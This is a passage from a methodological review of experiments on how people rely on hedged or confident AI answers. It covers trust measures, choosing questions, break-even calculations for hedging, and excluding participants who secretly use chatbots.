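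Mei and colleagues then tested a system, also called U-Lens, that lists the most doubtful passages in order of priority and explains what might be wrong with each. They compared it with plain labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Eighteen people each checked one text with each design before passing it on to an imaginary teammate. They had five "verification credits" per text, which they could spend on opening a Wikipedia page, asking an AI model, deferring judgement or discarding a claim based on their own knowledge. Since nobody could check everything, their choices showed what they prioritised.

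| | U-Lens | Labels on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages with no error (out of five) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Inspected passages that were worth inspecting | 92.4% | 50.2% |
| Right judgements about the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |
| Total time in minutes | 22.3 | 28.8 |

All the differences were significant except the one in right judgements. So U-Lens clearly changed where people looked, but the evidence that it improved their judgements is weak. The averages for the first and third rows fit 16 participants, not 18, which suggests that data from two people are missing.

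The first row uses outcome scoring, so it counts some sensible checks as mistakes. More seriously, people may neglect whatever the system hasn't marked. Six participants worried about fragmented reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts carefully. Studies with this design should therefore count all errors left in the final text, including unmarked ones.

### What trust ratings predict

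Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed also collected ratings. Eight asked about confidence, five used a Trust in Automation scale, and four measured perceived trust in other ways. Such ratings measure how people see a system and only modestly predict what people do.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The ratings explain about 18% of the variation in agreement. Within the groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlations were negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). If both calculations used the same measure of agreement, the positive correlation must come from differences between the groups, and within each group people who said they relied more on the AI tended to agree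 with it less. Researchers should always calculate the correlation within groups as well.

The kind of trust measured also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants said whether they approved of an expert's position before and after talking to an AI. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted how much they relied on it, and the evidence was weak (*p* = .040). Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert. Hedges that lower students' trust in AI might therefore barely change how they use it.

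A trust rating given after a session, like the competence ratings in Rel-A.I., may be a result of how people behaved. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a better design, in which people rate their trust after each problem and researchers test whether that rating predicts switching to the AI's answer on the next problem. The paper notes that earlier studies found no link between reliance and a person's general tendency to trust.

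Researchers usually measure willingness to use a system again with a rating, but they can also measure it through behaviour, by letting participants choose whether to have the AI's help on a few extra questions at the end of the experiment.

### Which measures researchers have validated

Researchers validate a measure by gathering evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, describes two trust scales that McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI applications: the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item version called S-TIAS. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. S-TIAS scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, though people may not act on that intention. According to the review, a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

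The review also covers a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of generative AI in problem solving. They developed it on 800 responses and confirmed its structure on another 730, and on 1,173 from a second activity. This is solid evidence that the questions are consistent with one another, but people may describe their own use as more reflective than it is, just as they seem to overstate their reading of sources.

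There is less evidence for the other measures. In the U-Lens study, two researchers independently rated the notes to the teammate and agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement shows that the ratings are consistent, but not that a teammate would find the higher-rated notes more useful.

Some evidence supports using clicks as a measure of satisfaction rather than checking. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) uses link clicks as a sign of success in a deployed research assistant, because people who clicked were more likely to come back. Reports that an AI model rated as high quality also drew more clicks than low-quality ones (5.5% against 3.8%). In a tool for finding papers, people click because they like what they see, so a researcher who treats every click as a sign of doubt could mistake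 satisfied users for sceptical ones.

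## Choosing the questions and the AI's answers

Researchers need questions with known answers to judge whether someone was right to rely on an AI, so many use trivia and other hard factual questions. For their medical experiment, Kim and colleagues required questions whose answers most lay people would not know, a popular search engine would not show immediately, and a computer could mark. They began with MedQuAD, a public dataset of medical questions and answers, made some of the questions harder to look up, and checked the answers against several sources.

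Participants who already know the answer have little reason to rely on the AI, so an experiment with easy questions would mostly measure what people know. Kim and colleagues chose questions for their 2025 experiment on explanations and sources that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, because they wanted to imitate people who ask about things they don't know. The capital-city game by Zhou and colleagues is a more extreme case, since hardly anyone knew the answers and every question was of the same type.

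### What hard factual questions leave out

People often notice that an answer is wrong because it conflicts with something they know. Even in the medical experiment, one participant overruled the AI because a couple of its answers "didn't make sense", and another found that the linked pages seemed to contradict it. Someone who has never heard of Palau's capital can't spot a wrong answer from what they know, so experiments that use hard trivia probably overestimate how much hedges affect people who ask about their own work or town.

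Participants also don't choose the questions. In *ChatBench* (2025), people recruited through Prolific talked to an AI to answer 13 assigned questions in a row from MMLU, a large set of exam-style multiple-choice questions used to test language models. The researchers acknowledge that people who really wanted to know the answers might behave differently. Participants who just want to finish the questions may be less likely to read the whole reply or ask a follow-up.

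Choosing questions that are hard to look up can also make an experiment underestimate how much hedges help. Outside an experiment, a quick search settles many factual questions, so a person who checks an answer because the AI hedged will often end up with the right one. In the medical experiment, the no-AI group searched on nearly every question and still got about a quarter of them wrong. Hedges that prompt checking would probably help more on ordinary questions than they did there.

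Every question in the medical experiment also had a definite yes-or-no answer. But people also ask assistants about matters on which the evidence is mixed, and then "it's not clear" may be the most accurate answer. Ten participants did attribute the hedges to the difficulty of the question. Researchers who want to study hedges that reflect mixed evidence could include questions that experts regard as open and let participants choose "the evidence is unclear". Questions such as which film to watch may have no right answer, in which case it makes little sense to talk about overreliance.

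### The tasks in earlier studies

Research on people who make decisions with AI help used a much wider range of tasks before chatbots became common. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a review of this research, sorts the tasks by domain. It gives no totals, but the papers it cites for each domain can be counted:

| Domain | Papers | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and business | 15 | Will this borrower repay a loan? |
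| Leisure | 13 | How high will this song rank in the charts? |
| Law and civic life | 12 | Will this defendant be arrested again? |
| Artificial | 9 | How many jelly beans are in the picture? |
| Medicine | 8 | Does this patient have a balance disorder? |
| Education | 7 | Will this student drop out? |
| Generic | 6 | Is this film review positive? |
| Professional | 6 | Which job does this short biography describe? |
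| Other | 12 | Is this hotel review fake? |

Some of the 73 papers appear under several domains. Only about five of the 73 had people answer questions, which ranged from mathematics problems to Quizbowl, a trivia competition. Experiments on hedges use factual questions much more often, so results about loans or defendants may not carry over to them.

According to the review, researchers often picked tasks because a dataset was available. Many used popular datasets to study whether defendants would reoffend, but few studied hiring, which lacked such datasets. In one common task, participants judge whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. That figure comes from a widely used dataset and is, according to the review, outdated and somewhat arbitrary. MMLU is similarly convenient for researchers who study chatbots because it covers many subjects and comes with an answer key, but it includes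 questions people rarely ask chatbots, such as how many edges a complete graph with ten vertices has.

The review recommends that researchers justify their choice of task and report its stakes, the expertise it requires, how subjective it is, and where the right answer comes from. In some tasks, such as labeling the objects in a photograph, people define the right answer, while in others it depends on events, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. People do well without help on many tasks of the first kind, but an AI may find patterns in the second kind that they miss. The review also warns that people may rely on an AI more from the start when they find a task harder, so results from such tasks, including hard trivia, may not hold where people outperform the AI.

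### How the subject changes reliance

Zhou and colleagues tested subject matter in Rel-A.I., their version of the game in which players compare several agents. Fifty players met five agents, each of which answered MMLU questions on one subject. All five used the same mixture of four confident, ten moderate and four hedged openings, and the answers stayed hidden. The table gives the share of replies that players relied on:

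| Wording | Mathematics | Algebra | Philosophy | Religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Hedged | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

Players relied on hedged replies about twice as often in the two mathematical subjects (13.3% on average) as in the other three (6.8%). In the abstract of the published version, Zhou and colleagues report this effect as 10% more reliance on questions that involve calculation. They suggest that people still think of computers as good at arithmetic. Players may also have seen less point in looking up a mathematical answer, because a search engine may not work it out for them.

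A pilot with other subject areas supports the calculation theory less well. Players relied on replies about psychology roughly as often as on replies about clinical knowledge, some of which involved drug doses. They relied most often on confident replies about psychology, at 89.1%.

For research on hedges, it matters more whether the hedge's effect depends on the subject, and in this game it hardly did. Compared with confident wording, hedged wording lowered reliance by 75 or 76 percentage points in mathematics, algebra and law, 77 in religion and 83 in philosophy. This supports ranking phrases using a single subject. But the answers were hidden, so the subject could affect reliance only through players' beliefs about the AI and about looking things up. When people can read the answers, they can also use their own knowledge, which varies by subject.

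### Proxy tasks

A bigger change in the task can reverse a result. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a real decision with a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for it. Participants in both online experiments saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal exceeded a certain share of fat and was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 65 of them saw explanations of its recommendations.

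Each participant who saw explanations got two kinds, photographs of similar meals and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

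Researchers who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that people prefer similar meals, but people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. They also did worse with the ingredient lists when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to rely on ratings. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

They think the proxy task forces people to study the AI's explanation, which people making a decision can skip. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, eleven people made the real decision while thinking aloud, which also makes people concentrate. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the two online experiments also differed in pay, the gaps in trust were small, and the reversal was in people's opinions. In the proxy task,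 the kind of explanation made no difference to how well people did.

Answering a trivia question with an AI's help is a real decision, though an unimportant one, so this is not direct evidence against using trivia. The closer parallel is the game with hidden answers, where a player who sees only "I think it's…" has to focus on the wording, just as someone predicting an AI's decision has to focus on its explanation. People who read a full reply may skip over the hedge to get to the answer.

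### Sampling questions as they occur in use

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. In one of his studies, an experimenter stopped a student at irregular intervals during her day and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Brunswik also used "ecological validity" in a narrower sense than most researchers do now, to mean how well a cue indicates the thing a person wants to judge. In his sense, the ecological validity of a hedge is how well it indicates that an answer is wrong.

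A representative design for a study of hedges would start with questions that people have asked assistants, such as those in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Researchers would draw a random sample of the questions that have checkable answers, put them to the assistant they want to study, and check the replies for errors. They would keep the errors and hedges as they occurred in the replies.

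*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) adapted 30 decision tasks from an earlier study, most of which had come from experts in behavioural and experimental economics, and gave each participant ten at random. Using an existing list kept the researchers from picking the tasks most likely to produce the effect they were looking for, but the list represents what economists study, which is not necessarily what people ask an AI. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) used three hand-picked topics, with six videos on each and three questions per video, and acknowledges that its findings may not hold for other topics or kinds of question.

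The main obstacle to representative design is that errors become rare as assistants improve. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a participant who answers eight questions sees 0.8 errors on average, and 43% of participants see none, so measuring overreliance would take a huge number of participants. An experiment can use fewer people if it includes a higher share of wrong answers than occurs in real use, then weights the results by the real shares of right and wrong answers.

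Weighting works only if the wrong answers in the experiment resemble the ones people would encounter in real use. Liu and colleagues instructed their chatbot to give false information. They interviewed misinformation researchers before choosing their tasks and intended the planted errors to resemble natural ones. A model's own mistakes tend to come on questions that people also find hard. In the medical experiment, where the errors were Copilot's own, the group without AI scored 77.9% on the questions Copilot got right and 64.7% on those it got wrong. People will therefore catch more of the errors planted in easy questions than of the model's own.

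### An AI that is wrong half the time

Kim and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 50%, partly so that participants who always agreed with it would do no better than chance. Their averages therefore apply to an AI that is wrong half the time. They also analyze the AI's right and wrong answers separately, so readers can work out the averages for a more accurate AI. If the AI is right with probability *a*, a group's expected accuracy is *a* times the group's accuracy on the questions the AI got right, plus (1 − *a*) times the group's accuracy on the others.

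| Group | AI right | AI wrong | Average if *a* = 50% | *a* = 75% | *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 88.5% | 33.0% | 61% | 75% | 83% |
| First-person hedge | 90.2% | 47.8% | 69% | 80% | 86% |
| Impersonal hedge | 88.7% | 40.1% | 64% | 77% | 84% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 71% | 75% | 77% |

(The averages for 50% differ a little from the published accuracy figures, which come from a model fitted to all eight questions at once.)

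The finding that access to the AI made people less accurate depends entirely on the even split between right and wrong AI answers. With an AI that is right about 75% of the time, people who see unhedged answers do as well as people without AI, and with a more accurate AI they do better. The advantage of first-person hedges over no hedges also shrinks, from about eight points to three, because people have fewer wrong answers to reject.

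### When a hedge helps

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each of the two hedged groups. These exploratory results make it possible to calculate how unreliable an answer has to be before a hedge on it does more good than harm. Let *L* be the accuracy people lose when a right answer carries a hedge, *G* the accuracy they gain when a wrong answer does, and *q* the share of hedged answers that are right. Hedging raises accuracy if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, which means

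*q* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

| | Impersonal hedge | First-person hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right, without and with the hedge | 94.8% → 83.1% | 92.9% → 89.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with the hedge | 32.8% → 48.0% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Loss on right answers (*L*) | 11.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Gain on wrong answers (*G*) | 15.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Break-even (*q*) | 56.5% | 69.4% |

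The impersonal hedge therefore helps only if fewer than about 56.5% of the hedged answers are right. On yes/no questions this leaves a narrow range, from 50% to about 56.5%, because an assistant whose hedged answers were right less than half the time could improve by reversing them.

For example, suppose an assistant answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 90 right, and hedges 20 of its answers, including five of the ten wrong ones. A hedged answer is then four times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one (25% against 6%), so the hedges are informative. But 15 of the 20 hedged answers are right. With impersonal hedges, people would lose 15 × 0.117 = 1.8 right answers and gain 5 × 0.152 = 0.8, a net loss of about one. With first-person hedges, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

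The 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested were much further from the threshold, since only 32% of their hedged answers were right. But those questions had four options. Someone who rejects a wrong answer still has three others to choose from, so *G* would probably be smaller and the break-even lower.

These thresholds are rough because they come from eight questions and an unplanned analysis, and because a ratio of small differences is unstable. For right answers without a first-person hedge, the paper's text gives 92.2% but its figure gives 92.9%, and this 0.7-point difference moves the break-even from about 69% to about 74%. Researchers who report a break-even should include a confidence interval, which they can get by repeatedly resampling both participants and questions.

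**The choice of baseline.** The earlier table seems to contradict these thresholds, because neither hedged group was less accurate than the no-hedge group when the AI was right. Hedging therefore appears to help however accurate the AI is. A likely reason is that hedging some answers made the unhedged ones more convincing. When the AI was right and did not hedge, people in the impersonal group answered 94.8% of questions correctly, against 88.5% in the no-hedge group. This offset their lower accuracy when the AI was right but hedged.

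If the no-hedge group is the baseline for the impersonal hedge, *L* falls to 5.4 points, *G* is 15.0, and the break-even rises to about 74%. Comparing answers within a group is the better way to decide which answers an assistant that already hedges should hedge. To decide whether an assistant should hedge at all, researchers need to compare groups, because that comparison includes the effect of hedging on the assistant's unhedged answers.

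People would probably react differently to each right or wrong answer if the AI were more accurate, but all these calculations assume they wouldn't. Someone who keeps finding that hedged answers are right may stop paying attention to hedges, which would shrink both *L* and *G*. The break-even would stay the same only if both shrank by the same proportion. In the Rel-A.I. experiment on prior interactions, players relied more on the same moderate phrases when the agent's other replies were hedged, which also suggests that reactions to a phrase depend on the replies around it.

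Researchers can test the assumption by randomly assigning participants to an AI that is right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, with the same hedges on the same share of answers. Participants need to learn how accurate their AI is, from feedback or from the researchers. Otherwise, the groups might behave alike only because nobody noticed the difference in accuracy.

### Pasting in hedges or letting the model write them

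Once researchers have the questions and the AI's answers, they have to produce hedged versions. Kim and colleagues did this by adding a templated hedge to the start of the answer and leaving the rest unchanged, so any difference in how people reacted had to come from the hedge. First-person hedges combined one of two openings ("I'm not certain" or "I'm not sure") with one of four continuations, such as "it seems to me" or "I would guess". Impersonal hedges combined one of three openings with a single continuation.

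They argue that this kept the replies realistic, because language models already produced phrases like "I'm not sure, but". In 2023, Zhou and colleagues collected about 125,000 replies from nine models and found nearly 53,000 uses of "I'm not sure", although most of their prompts asked the models to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. The phrase is therefore realistic, but the explanation after it may not be, because the hedge was added to text written without any doubt. A model that was unsure might have described conflicting sources or qualified individual claims.

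The alternative is to have the model write the whole reply with its uncertainty included. The reply reads naturally, but it may be shorter, vaguer or organised differently than a version without the uncertainty, and researchers can't tell which difference people reacted to. A reasonable compromise is to collect replies that the model hedged without being asked to, and delete the hedge to make the comparison version. Researchers then need to check that each shortened reply still makes sense and gives the same answer.

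Where the uncertainty appears in a reply also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty information about tokens (words or parts of words), relations within the answer, and the answer as a whole. Token-level information made people agree with the AI more. The other two kinds lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Relation-level information also led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty information instead of checking. An experiment with a single hedge at the start of each reply can't show how people would react to doubts attached to particular claims.

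### One wording or several

If every hedged answer begins with "I'm not sure, but", the results may apply only to that phrase. Zhou and colleagues found very different reliance rates even for phrases in the same category, such as "I think it's" and "I believe it's". Randomly assigning several phrases to questions reduces the influence of any one unusual phrase and shows how much the wording matters. Each phrase will have few trials, so researchers should average across phrases unless they planned to compare them.

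Comparing categories of wording is harder, because phrases that seem to differ only in grammar may also differ in meaning. In early Rel-A.I. experiments, Zhou and colleagues tried to compare personal and impersonal wording but gave up because "I'm certain it's" and "It's certain it's" differed too much in meaning.

The same problem affects the comparison in the medical experiment. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 51.5% of the impersonal group and 41.3% of the first-person group cited conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question. In the impersonal group, 7.4% cited limitations of the AI itself, compared with 20.7% in the first-person group. So people who read "I'm not sure" were more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the AI, and less likely to attribute it to the evidence or the question, than people who read "it's not clear". Any difference in reliance could come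 from this difference in interpretation rather than from the use of "I". A few participants thought the AI was avoiding blame or was programmed not to give medical advice, so they may not have taken the hedge as information about the answer.

### Random or calibrated placement

Researchers can put hedges on answers at random or make them match the AI's accuracy. Random placement, as in the medical experiment, gives them all the combinations of hedging and correctness they need to calculate a break-even. In the calibrated version of the capital-city game, every hedged answer was wrong, so researchers could not measure how often a hedge would have led people to reject a right answer.

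Placing hedges at random misleads participants, who may reasonably assume that the AI has a reason for each one. Feedback would teach them that the hedges are unrelated to whether the answers are correct, so random placement works best in experiments without feedback. Researchers who want to predict the effect of a particular assistant should instead keep the hedges where that assistant puts them.

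When hedges appear where the model placed them, they may fall more often on hard questions, so people may do worse on hedged answers just because the questions are harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by preparing two versions of every reply the model hedged, one with the hedge and one without, and randomly choosing which one each participant sees. The comparison then covers the same questions, and hedged answers are correct as often as they are in the assistant's actual output, so the results apply to that assistant without reweighting.

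### Stored replies or a live model

With stored replies, everyone who sees a question sees the same text, and researchers can grade each answer and check each hedge beforehand. Kim and colleagues used stored replies in their 2025 experiment, and they acknowledge that it is better described as a study of how people react to specific replies than of how they interact with a language model. Participants can't ask what the uncertainty is about, which may be the most natural reaction to a hedge.

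A live model allows follow-up questions, but it may hedge for one participant and not for another on the same question, and the provider may update it during the study. Researchers also have to assess replies they have never seen. They can still control the model to some extent through its instructions. In the experiment on video content, the researchers ran a helpful and a deceiving version of one model, and report that it consistently gave correct or deceptive information as intended. Hedges are harder to control this way, because a model told at the start to sound unsure may drop its hedges or add new ones when someone questions it.

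A mixed design keeps most of the benefits of both stored and live replies. The first reply to each question is stored in advance, with the hedge randomly included or left out, and a live model answers any follow-up questions. The main comparison covers all participants' final answers, including those of people who asked no follow-up questions. Researchers can also use the follow-up questions to test whether the hedge made people look into the uncertainty. They should give the live model the exact text the participant saw, so that its answers don't contradict the hedge.

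## Recruiting participants and keeping the data clean

How people react to a hedge depends on what they know, how much they care about the answer and how often they have used a chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable whoever takes part. A study of crowdworkers can therefore show that a hedge changed their behavior, but not that doctors or people in Brazil would react to the same degree.

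### Who takes part

| Pool | Adequate for claims about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Lay people's reactions, but only with heavy screening | Much of the data may come from careless people or chatbots |
| Prolific | Which wordings lay people react to, and why | Practised participants answer questions they didn't choose |
| Students | Long, supervised tasks with a live chatbot | They are younger and more educated than the public |
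| Domain experts | Decisions in their own job | Few will take part, so estimates are imprecise |
| An assistant's own users | Reactions to hedges in that product | Researchers often don't know which answers were right |

Kim and colleagues compared the 404 people in their medical experiment with US census figures. Only 2.9% were 65 or older, against 16.8% of the population. A four-year degree was the highest qualification for 58.7%, against 22.1% of the population. Older people tend to have more medical questions, so the sample underrepresents the people for whom the topic matters most.

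Crowdworkers are also experienced study participants. Kim and colleagues required at least 2,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rating, which they acknowledge excluded newcomers. Zhou and colleagues required 100 tasks and a 97% rating on Prolific for the capital-city game. Workers with this much experience have probably learned to look for whatever a study is varying, so they may notice a phrase like "I'm not sure" more often than someone in a hurry for an answer.

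Experts react to an AI differently from lay people, and they should, because someone who is usually right without help has more reason to overrule it than someone who is guessing. A hedge that improves crowdworkers' decisions could therefore be useless or harmful to specialists. Finding out requires testing specialists, who are hard to recruit. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) had responses from about 500 people on Prolific, but only 48 lawyers and judges completed its survey.

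Students are easier to find and willing to sit through long sessions, but supervision changes what they do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports that 88 student volunteers in an in-person pilot in spring 2025 didn't browse other websites during the survey, as online participants often do. A laboratory study of students will therefore probably underestimate how often people check an answer elsewhere or leave the task.

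The medical experiment and the capital-city game were both run in English with only US-based participants. People hedge differently in different languages, so translating "I'm not sure, but" may produce a phrase that sounds ruder or more doubtful than the original. Researchers who want to make claims about another country should recruit there and take the hedges from replies that assistants write in the local language.

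### Five rules for discarding responses

Kim and colleagues first recruited only workers with the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants for past performance, because their pilots without strict requirements had produced unusable data. After a week they had 101 of the 432 responses they wanted, so they dropped the requirement, a fallback they had planned before starting, and collected 555 more. They discarded 5% of the first batch and 44.5% of the second, which left 96 and 308 people, for a final sample of 404.

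| Reason for discarding a response | Responses it applied to |
|---|---|
| Answered a hidden question that only bots can see | 1 |
| Gave the same answer to all eight questions | 86 |
| Finished in under five minutes | 21 |
| Scored under 75% when asked which questions they had seen | 180 |
| Wrote comments that were off-topic or identical to someone else's | 101 |

Many responses broke several rules, so the numbers add up to more than 252. The researchers read every comment by hand, as the last rule required, and caught 47 responses that the automatic checks had missed. One of these comments began "I cannot directly access or analyze the responses of other AI systems", presumably a chatbot's reply to the question. Other comments appeared word for word under three or four different accounts. The researchers judged the comments without considering which group the person was in.

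The main strength of the exclusion rules is that none of them depends on whether the participant agreed with the AI or answered correctly. However, the speed and memory checks probably removed some of the most overreliant people along with the careless ones, because somebody who accepts every AI answer at a glance will finish quickly and remember few of the questions. People outside experiments skim too, so overreliance in the remaining sample is likely to be lower than among everyone who might use such a search engine.

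The checks could also distort the comparison between groups if hedges made people read more carefully and so pass more often. Kim and colleagues report exclusions by rule and by batch, but not by group. The final group sizes, which were 104, 92, 94 and 114, allow a rough test. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, and equally likely to fail the checks in each, sizes at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time. So there is no sign that the hedges affected who was discarded, although this test would miss a modest effect.

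Kim and colleagues kept the data from the people in the two hedged groups, about one in ten, who said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any hedges. Removing them would have meant comparing attentive readers in the hedged groups with everyone in the unhedged group, which would have made hedging look more effective than it is.

### Removing people by their score

In the versions of their game that gave players points, Zhou and colleagues removed the 20% of players with the lowest scores to get rid of spammers. But players scored well by relying on Marvin when it was right and looking the answer up when it was wrong, which is the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure.

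Suppose 25 people play the version in which every confident reply is right and every hedged one is wrong. Twenty of them follow the wording and choose correctly 97% of the time, and the other five choose correctly 50% of the time. Dropping the five lowest scorers raises the average from 87.6% to 97%. Those five may be spammers who clicked at random, but they may also be honest people who didn't realise that the wording mattered, and the experiment should measure how many such people there are.

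Dropping low scorers raises the average even if everyone is equally good at the game, because some players score low through bad luck. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the lowest fifth raises the average by 0.35 standard deviations. For players who each have an 80% chance of choosing correctly in each of 50 rounds, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so the average would rise from 80% to about 82%. The increase is larger when players also differ in skill.

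The 97% accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report for the calibrated setting is therefore probably too high. The filter's effect on their comparison between settings is harder to predict. If Marvin's confident mistakes badly misled a few players and hardly affected the rest, the filter removed the players who were misled most, and overconfidence does more lasting harm than the published figures indicate.

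Researchers can avoid the problem by screening people before randomly assigning them to groups, for example with a question about the instructions, so that the hedges can't affect who is removed. If they need to screen by performance, they can use a practice block that everyone completes before assignment, and say that the results apply only to people who passed. For checks that have to come later, such as reading comments, they should fix the rules in advance, apply them without knowing which group each person was in, and report how many people each rule removed from each group. They should also publish the main result with nobody removed, so readers can see whether an effect depends on the exclusions.

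### Participants who answer with AI

Some crowdworkers now give study questions to a chatbot, which can bias a reliance experiment as well as add noise. Suppose people in a no-AI group get 70% of the questions right on their own, and a fifth of them secretly use a chatbot that gets 95% right. The group will score 75%, and the study's AI will look less useful than it is. If a fifth of the people in every other group do the same, and their chatbot's answers don't depend on the study's hedges, a six-point effect of hedging will be measured as 4.8 points.

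Estimates of how commonly participants use language models vary widely. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one on a text-summarization task. Xu and Malkin, who cite the figure, point out that this task isn't typical of survey research. Summarizing is also easy to hand off to a chatbot.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, compared four surveys from 2021 with three from 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. They used OpenAI models to classify each written answer as AI-generated or not. For every survey except one from 2021, they also measured how closely the answers resembled AI answers they had generated.

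| Detection method | Flagged in 2021 | Flagged in 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% |
| Asking GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% |
| Similarity of at least 0.7 | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Similarity of at least 0.9 | 0.2% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the answers flagged in the first column are presumably all false alarms. Zhang and colleagues prefer the GPT-3.5 figures because that model made the fewest false alarms of those they tried. Their conclusion that AI-written answers became more common is plausible, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Estimates of the later share range from 2% to 56% depending on the method, and one method shows a small fall. The surveys also covered different subjects, from smart-home devices to cybercrime, and came from different platforms.

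Xu and Malkin found far more suspicious behavior on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In July and August 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms and recorded every keystroke, copy and paste. They flagged participants as suspicious if they both copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using AI. This applied to 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants. Among the Mechanical Turk participants, 40.8% had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

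The Prolific figure amounts to four people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but a drop from four to none could be chance. The request is easy to add, so researchers should include it anyway. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% of people still used AI, and 29.4% of responses were nonsense or a bare "yes" or "no".

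The gap between the platforms is so large that it would remain even with considerable error in the detection method. This is strong evidence against using Mechanical Turk for new reliance experiments without much stricter screening than an approval rating, which Xu and Malkin also required.

The usual quality checks no longer work well for catching participants who use AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for the others, so a minimum time would not have caught them, though the difference was not significant. Their answers to odd questions were more revealing. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. But people can easily avoid being caught by such questions once they know about them.

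Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors on three surveys from before 2020, so people must have written the original answers. They added answers that language models had generated from the question alone, and others from an AI agent that imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random AI response as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing detectors reached 0.81 to 0.93 on the answers generated from the question alone, but averaged only 0.61 on the imitations.

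Their own method uses all of a participant's answers together. For example, the agents wrote answers of more even length than people and filled in optional questions that people skipped. The method averaged 0.75 on the imitations. When set to flag 5% of real people, it caught 27.7% of the agents. In a study with 360 people and 40 agents, that setting would remove about 11 agents and 18 people. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), which draws on two Prolific surveys, likewise treats a detector's output as a probability that can't replace human judgement.

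Video checks currently look more promising. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2026 manuscript in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, while AI agents passed in only 17% of 240 runs. But agents are improving quickly, and the check doesn't stop a person from watching the video and then asking a chatbot to answer the questions.

Nearly all the evidence on participants' use of AI concerns written answers, but most reliance experiments collect clicks. A participant who asks a chatbot about shingles and then ticks "no" leaves no pasted or written text to check. The researchers might see that the person copied the question, but people also copy questions into search engines. Nobody has a good estimate of how often participants use chatbots to answer yes/no questions. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension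 question that current chatbots answered easily, compared with 90.9% of other participants. This suggests that many suspected AI users used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

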